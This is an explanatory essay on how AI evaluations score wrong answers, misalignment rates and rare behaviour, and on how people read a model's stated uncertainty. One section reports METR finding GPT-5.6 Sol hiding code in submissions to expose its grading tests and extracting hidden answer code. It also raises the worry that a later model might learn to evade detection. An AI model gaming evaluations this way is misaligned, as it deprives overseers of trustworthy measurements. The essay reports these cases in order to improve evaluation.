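*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Models are instructed in the prompt to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer has a penalty of 1. The paper cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason for penalising errors.

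The paper also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. Readers can use this rate and the accuracy to calculate the score at other penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 39 | −10 | −159 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | about 0 | −117 |
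| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 36 | 5 | −89 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 16 | −6 | −71 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 ties for first and the model that always abstains comes last. With a penalty of 4, the order reverses. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) rescored results from four public groups of models this way and found eight reversals between pairs. In one, a model with 16% accuracy overtakes one with 39% at a penalty of 0.834, which matches the figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.

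A model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

Other tests use different rules. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that search documents before answering, and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 4, so answering raises a system's expected score only when its confidence is above 80%. It does not tell the systems about the penalty, because it aims to measure how the products behave as sold. This is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely state a confidence threshold, but a low score may then reflect a product designed for users who mind errors less.

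*VB* (2026), a test of what is visible in photographs, gives 0.25 points for abstaining, none for a wrong answer, and points equal to the model's stated confidence for a right one. This rule still rewards guessing. If the two possible labels are equally likely, a model that picks one at random with complete stated confidence earns 0.5 points on average, twice the credit for abstaining. It is also not a proper scoring rule, because overstating confidence never lowers a model's score.

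At least one general ranking also penalizes wrong answers, though less obviously. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% on one minus the hallucination rate. Raschka, who breaks down the index by category, identifies this as version 5.0. Together, the two parts discourage some guesses, but which ones depends on the model. For a model with 40% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, answering one more question raises the total on average only if the chance of being right is above about 59%. For a model with 20% on both measures, the threshold is about 42%.

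The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, since a model can reach 0% by never answering. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the lowest rate as 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. An earlier version of the list had MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, in first place with 1%. Readers would need that model's accuracy and the number of questions it attempted to tell whether it recognised the limits of its knowledge or declined nearly every question.

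*I-CALM* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish these explanations. When a model abstains, the evaluator asks for its best guess. If most of the guesses are wrong, the model abstained on the right questions. If the guesses are right as often as its other answers, it abstained indiscriminately.

Graders also have to recognise abstentions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) scored open models in two ways with the t/(1 − t) penalty. One way counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a suitable phrase. For one version of the OLMo 3 model, the two scores differed by 0.309 at t = 0.75, and the phrase rule alone accounted for 0.273 of that gap.

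### Scores from model graders

Safety evaluators often need to judge long conversations or an agent's actions, which are harder to grade than short factual answers. They usually give a second model a transcript and a set of criteria, and it returns either a label, such as "harmful", or a score out of 100. Evaluators report the share of harmful labels as the misalignment rate and the mean of the scores as an average alignment score. This average is different from the opinion alignment score in survey research.

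An average score does not show how much the scores vary. Suppose one model scores 95 out of 100 on every reply, while another scores 100 on 95% of replies and 0 on the rest. Both average 95, but someone who gets 20 replies from the second model has a 64% chance that at least one scores 0.

Converting the scores to a misalignment rate separates the two models, but which one looks worse depends on the cutoff. If the evaluator counts scores below 50 as misaligned, the rates are 0% for the first model and 5% for the second. If the cutoff is 97, they are 100% and 5%. The second model has the higher median, 100 against 95. An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the distribution of scores, or at least the mean and the share of very low scores.

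The grader's mistakes matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of replies, and the grader catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. The reported rate would be 0.09% + 1.00% = 1.09%, compared with 1% for a model that never misbehaves. More test prompts would not fix this, because the grader would keep making the same mistakes. A person has to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies.

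Grading criteria can change a ranking even if the grader applies them perfectly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether 17 models acting as agents hold back when they should. A judge passes agents that refuse, ask for clarification or point out the problem. It fails agents that withhold the critical action but say nothing, which happened in 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint. Giving half credit for silence barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.958 with the original). With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.809, and Kimi K2.5 gained 24.1 percentage points on the main measure. *AgentAbstain* keeps the strict rule because a silent agent leaves the user with nothing to act on. That is reasonable for measuring usefulness, but someone who only wants to know how often agents take a harmful action would count silence as a success.

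### Rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no cases (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), but a million replies will include about 100. An evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a test of 1,000 prompts finds none, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 cases in a million replies.

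The same overall rate can describe different risks. Every prompt might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, or one prompt in 10,000 might produce it every time. In the second case, anyone who discovers that prompt can produce the behaviour at will.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such risks from small tests. It starts from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to the prompt shows the behaviour. An ordinary test samples only one reply, which may be harmless even when this probability is above zero. The method has four steps.

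1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line between these values and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are, for example 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose p is 0.000006 for the top 1 in 100 prompts and 0.00012 for the top 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p is 12 for the first and 9 for the second. A straight line in step 3 means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor, here 3/4, each time prompts become ten times rarer, so it will be 6.75 for the top 1 in 10,000 and 5.06 for the top 1 in 100,000. These values correspond to probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.006. A test of 1,000 prompts thus predicts that the worst prompt in 100,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 160 attempts.

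Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

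The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten over all test sizes. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts also depend on prompts after release resembling the test prompts, and a determined attacker will look for ones that don't. The method is still more informative than a report of zero failures, which doesn't show how close the model came to failing.

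### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published three very different estimates of the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

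| How METR counted cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

None of these rules cleanly measures what the model could do by legitimate means. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answers. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

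METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors.

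METR also warns that a low rate of observed misbehaviour is not always good news. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A misalignment rate alone doesn't show whether a model has improved or has become better at hiding its behaviour.

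OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Artificially lowered confidence

A model's owner may also have reasons to distort its uncertainty. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, show that an owner can lower a model's confidence on chosen cases without changing its predicted labels, so an audit of its accuracy would not detect this. They describe a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants. It makes the model "uncertain" about them and sends them through a burdensome review instead of rejecting them.

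One proposed check for artificially lowered confidence uses calibration. An auditor supplies a reference dataset with known answers, and the owner runs the model on it. If the model's confidence is 0.55 on cases it gets right 95% of the time, the 0.4 gap suggests that something has lowered its confidence. The owner must also provide a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets the auditor verify the calculation without seeing the model's weights. This prevents the owner from inventing the confidence values.

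The reference data have to include enough of the affected cases. If only 2% of the dataset is affected, a gap of 0.4 in those cases adds only 0.008 to the average calibration error, which an auditor could easily overlook. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be underconfident for innocent reasons.

### Incentives and documented gaming

Of these examples, only METR's documents actual gaming of an evaluation, in that case by the model. Rabanser and colleagues demonstrate that manipulation is possible, but their lender is hypothetical. Kalai and colleagues show that common benchmarks reward guessing, and argue that developers in effect optimise for those benchmarks when they choose data and training methods. Their experiment shows which kind of model the grading favours, but not that any developer chose a model because it guessed more.

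Models would make things up even without this incentive. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the error rate after initial training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Benchmarks could help explain why later training has not removed these errors. This is plausible because Tan and colleagues found that confidence rewards changed how often models attempted a question. But nobody has measured how much of the problem comes from benchmarks.

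### The case for headline figures

Plain accuracy is the right measure for some uses. A programmer who can run tests on each suggested fix loses little when one fails, so the penalty for a wrong answer should be close to zero. An average is enough if the harm from errors simply adds up and no single error is catastrophic.

A fixed headline figure also makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. A developer that can publish any of ten measures can advertise the one on which its model does best. METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure is useful for this reason, even though it worked badly for GPT-5.6 Sol.

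The figure should come with a margin of error, because the highest score on a leaderboard tends to be partly luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the top score is more than one percentage point too high on 7 of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two models share first place with 79.2%, but the paper's analysis puts 13 models in the leading group. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the paper lowers the top score by 3.86 points and finds 19 of 81 models in the leading group.

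Publishing more than the headline figure can take little extra work. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting results over a range of penalties for wrong answers, so that developers can use the ranking for the penalty that matches how serious errors are for them. If the instructions do not mention a penalty, the evaluator only has to publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and readers can calculate the score for any penalty. The evaluator has to rerun the test for each penalty if the instructions state one, because a model that follows the rule will change which questions it answers.

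## Experiments on how people use a reported uncertainty

Leaving out part of a distribution does no harm if the person making the decision would not have used it. A single score is enough when the decision and its losses are fixed, but chatbot users make many different decisions and usually see no score. They have to judge from an answer's wording whether to rely on it. Experiments can measure how well people do this, and whether a number, a list of possible answers or a written description would help.

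### What people infer from an answer's wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each participant judged answers to 40 questions, seeing the question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the model's confidence. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

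For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when the researchers asked whether its answer was true. The table shows how well each source of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones for the 122 participants who read ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, participants' estimates |
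|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants did only slightly better than guessing, so most of the information in the models' probabilities did not reach them. The gap between the participants' AUROC and the models' may be somewhat exaggerated, because the paper's formula gives no credit for ties, and people who answer in round numbers probably produce more ties than a model does. If the calculation followed that formula and a tenth of the right-wrong pairs were tied, the participants' AUROC would be 0.05 too low.

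People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who believed they knew the subject judged it about as well as the others. With GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.289 for participants who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% and 0.292 for the rest.

The other 179 participants read altered explanations. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. More confident wording raised participants' estimates considerably. Longer explanations also raised them, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

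Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that matched the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, this only simulated an experiment in which the wording was consistently informative. People in such an experiment might rely on the wording more if they learned that it was informative.

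Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. Their accuracy was 51% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, close to the models' own 52% and 47%. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

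Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to the participants' lack of independent knowledge. The task also gave them little use for a confidence estimate. Suppose someone correctly believes that the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right and knows nothing about the other three options. Those have a 20% chance on average, so the model's answer is still the best choice. The same estimate would be useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert, but the experiment allowed neither.

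The three models are now old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently. But showing users a newer model's confidence would not necessarily solve the problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered test of commercially available models, in which confidence still exceeded accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Users who believed these figures would trust the models too much on hard tasks, where errors are most likely.

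### Conformal prediction sets

Another way to communicate uncertainty is to give several possible answers. *Conformal prediction* uses a model's probabilities to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen average rate, called the *coverage*. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which has four steps.

1. Collect n examples with known labels that the model did not see in training.
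2. Give each example a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to its true label.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply 1 − α by n + 1, round up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every label whose own score (one minus its probability) is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as cat, dog or fox, and nine labelled photographs have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.75, and a set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the ninth score, 0.90, and the minimum probability is 0.10.

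| Probabilities of cat, dog and fox | Set at 80% coverage | Set at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | cat | cat, dog, fox |
| 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | cat, dog | cat, dog |

These are the two distributions that entropy and the highest probability rank in opposite orders. Set size does not show which is more uncertain either, because the second photograph has the larger set at 80% coverage and the first does at 90%.

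The coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as the new photograph and the nine labelled ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. In eight of those ten cases, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true label.

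The 80% is an average and does not apply to each set. For example, a set that lists all three labels is always right. Coverage can differ between kinds of input. Suppose 80% of photographs are taken in daylight and the rest at night. If the sets are right for 95% of the daylight photographs and 20% of the night ones, overall coverage is still 80%.

No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. Some methods come close to guaranteeing it for chosen groups, but they need more labelled examples. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as giving "personalized" uncertainty.

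The 80% figure is also an average over repeated draws of the labelled examples. When a threshold is set from only nine examples, its long-run coverage typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 999 examples, the typical difference is about 1.3 points.

### A trial of prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal sets in a preregistered randomised trial. Participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of named entity in Wikipedia sentences. Each person did one task and received either no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. The researchers chose the conformal threshold so that both kinds of set would contain the right label about equally often.

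| Task | Best label right | Three likeliest include the right label | Conformal set includes it | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Named entities | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given three labels (p < 0.05). People given conformal sets were not always faster than people given no help.

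Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people use the uncertainty conveyed by a conformal set's size. A simpler explanation is that conformal sets left fewer wrong labels to rule out. The researchers also withheld the model's ranking of the labels, so people shown three labels could not tell which one ranked first, but a conformal set with only one label revealed it. The object sets had an average size of 1.68, so if none was empty, at least 32% of them had only one label.

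The trial had no group that saw only the model's best label, so it does not show whether sets are better than a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Babbar and colleagues (2022) that made this comparison. Babbar and colleagues hand-picked images to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong or some of the sets were smaller, so their results may not apply to ordinary images.

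A set also leaves the final choice open, because it does not show how likely each of its members is. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer any patient whose chance of melanoma is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the model correctly gives melanoma a probability of 8%, the 90% threshold from the example above would leave it out of the set. A doctor who considered only the listed conditions might then not refer the patient, whereas the probability itself would have led to a referral.

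### The argument for more than a number

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that one or two numbers are not enough for an assistant that can hold a conversation. They first object that common definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. For example, the all-or-nothing belief discussed earlier has the highest epistemic uncertainty if measured by disagreement, but close to the lowest if measured by how many models remain plausible. A third definition uses the distance from the training data, so it gives no fixed answer.

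Researchers also disagree about how to define aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that more data will not remove. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric because no straight line could avoid them, while others do not, because fitting a curve could avoid them.

In a conversation, the label can change from epistemic to aleatoric once the assistant stops asking questions. Because of these conflicts, a figure labelled "epistemic" means little without its formula, but a well-defined number may still be useful.

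Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci propose three directions for research. The first is to recognise requests that leave out necessary information. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country, but a user would not learn from a confidence of 50% that naming a country would resolve the uncertainty. They cite a finding that 56% of test questions in a collection of Google queries had ambiguities of this kind.

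The second is to ask follow-up questions. Asking too many will lose the user's interest, but an assistant that asks none must either cover every possibility or silently assume the missing details. The cited evidence on models' ability to do this is discouraging but old. The best model in one test, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and human annotators found only 53% of the follow-up questions helpful.

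The third is to describe the remaining uncertainty in words, including the competing answers, the reasons for doubt and the information that would help. They expect this to help human decision-makers more than a number would, because users may blindly trust a high number. Their evidence is what users reported in another study, not a comparison of decisions. They also accept that numbers are better when another program reads the output, because a program can apply a threshold to a number more easily than interpret a paragraph.

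### Measuring a written summary

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of how accurately a written summary describes the answers a model would give if asked the same question repeatedly. The idea is that a perfect summary should be as useful as the answers themselves for predicting the model's next answer.

1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and obtain a summary to test.
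2. Sample another answer and blank out one word.
3. Ask a second model, the judge, to predict the missing word from the summary and the rest of the answer.
4. Ask it again with the 50 answers in place of the summary.
5. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the judge's two distributions over words.
6. Average the distances over many words, answers and questions.

A score of zero means that the summary and the samples lead to the same predictions. In the paper's example, the question is who was Australia's first prime minister, and the judge predicts the surname after "Edmund". It gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 based on the summary, compared with 0.78 and 0.18 based on the samples. If all words count as equally far apart, the distance is 0.10, because a tenth of the probability would have to move to make the two sets of predictions match.

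The researchers tested the measure on pairs of summaries of known quality. It ranked good summaries above summaries with altered facts in 98.8% of pairs, and above accurate but incomplete summaries in 93.2%. A language model asked to rate the summaries directly did almost as well on the first test (98.3%), but ranked the good summary higher in only 47.3% of pairs on the second.

Another study compared SelfReflect with human raters on 200 trivia questions. The raters saw ten sampled answers and two summaries, and chose the summary that fitted the answers better. Five people judged each pair. Agreement, measured with *Krippendorff's alpha* (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), was 0.690 between SelfReflect and the majority of raters, and 0.723 between individual raters. The comparison slightly favours SelfReflect, because the majority view of five people is more stable than one person's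 judgment. The raters judged only how well the summaries fitted the answers, and did not use them to make decisions.

### Models describing their own answers

The researchers then tested whether 20 models could summarise their own answer distributions. The baseline was each model's ordinary answer, produced by taking the most likely token at each step. Scores are in thousandths, and lower is better.

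| Model | Ordinary answer | Asked for a summary | Asked to reason, then summarise | Given 20 sampled answers to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Without the samples, most models' summaries were no better than a single ordinary answer, and many were worse. Three results beat the ordinary answer, by no more than about two thousandths, although the paper says that no unaided method did. All three came from models with at most eight billion parameters. Four models trained for long reasoning also did worse than the ordinary answer. Training another model on 10,000 good summaries improved its scores on the training questions but not on new ones.

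Giving a model 20 of its own sampled answers improved the score for 19 of the 20 models, by 4 to 14 thousandths. These gains are hard to interpret without a comparison. On one set of questions, people who summarised the answers of Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model scored 88 when given samples. The gain was larger where answers varied more. For Qwen2.5 72B, it was about 4 thousandths on TriviaQA, where 85% of questions had one consistent answer, and about 9 thousandths on SimpleQA, where 18% did.

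The unaided summaries often listed alternatives that the model would rarely or never give. When Qwen2.5 72B was asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, it reasoned and then offered two dates in 1679, which would suggest to a reader that only the day was in doubt. Ten sampled answers gave years from 1616 to 1886, and none gave 1679.

Across all questions, this model's unaided summaries mentioned more than one answer in 67% of cases where its samples agreed and 85% of cases where they did not. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues describe mentioning more than one answer as nearly independent of whether the samples agreed. The 18-point difference makes that description a little too strong, but summaries that express doubt this often are a poor warning that the samples disagree.

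SelfReflect does not measure whether a summary is true or easy to read. If a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, "Sydney" is a perfect summary of its answers. A summary that listed all 50 samples would also score very well, so the researchers recommend reporting the summary's length alongside its score. Drawing and summarising 20 samples took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

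### The costs of a fuller report

A fuller report takes longer to read, and the extra text may not help. In the SelfReflect tests, ordinary answers averaged 105 characters, summaries of 20 samples averaged 219, and unaided summaries written after reasoning averaged 303. Longer reports may also make readers more confident without improving their judgment, as longer explanations did in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. A list of alternatives might instead lower confidence by drawing attention to doubt, but the experiment varied only the length of the explanation and the stated confidence.

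A reader given a summary of several possible answers also still has to choose one. On one set of questions, 76.0% of Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its samples included the right answer, compared with 71.3% of its ordinary answers, as graded by a language model. The 4.7-percentage-point gain helps only readers who can pick out the right answer from the list. Other readers would probably take the first or most likely answer, just as most participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues took the single answer they were given.

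A description is most likely to be worth its length when the user can do more than choose from the list. If an assistant explains that the release date depends on the country, the user can name the country. If it says that two sources conflict, the user can check them. A user given only a confidence figure might investigate, but would not know from the figure where to start.

The studies above each tested part of this question.

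| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Levels of stated confidence and lengths of explanation | Estimated chance of being right, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
| Cresswell and colleagues | No help, three labels and conformal sets | Accuracy and speed |
| Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues | Pairs of written summaries | Which summary fitted the sampled answers |

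None of the three experiments gave people a confidence figure, a set and a written summary for the same questions, so their results cannot be used to rank the three formats. The first did not show participants the model's numerical confidence, and the third did not ask participants to make any decisions.

A trial that could do so would present the same answer distribution in each format and let participants accept an answer, look for more information or refer the question to someone else. It would also need to assign a penalty to each kind of error. Hullman and colleagues point out that scoring decisions by accuracy gives all mistakes the same weight and counts a sensible decision as wrong if the less likely outcome occurs. A doctor who refers every patient with an 8% chance of melanoma would be scored as wrong 92% of the time, even if every referral was justified.
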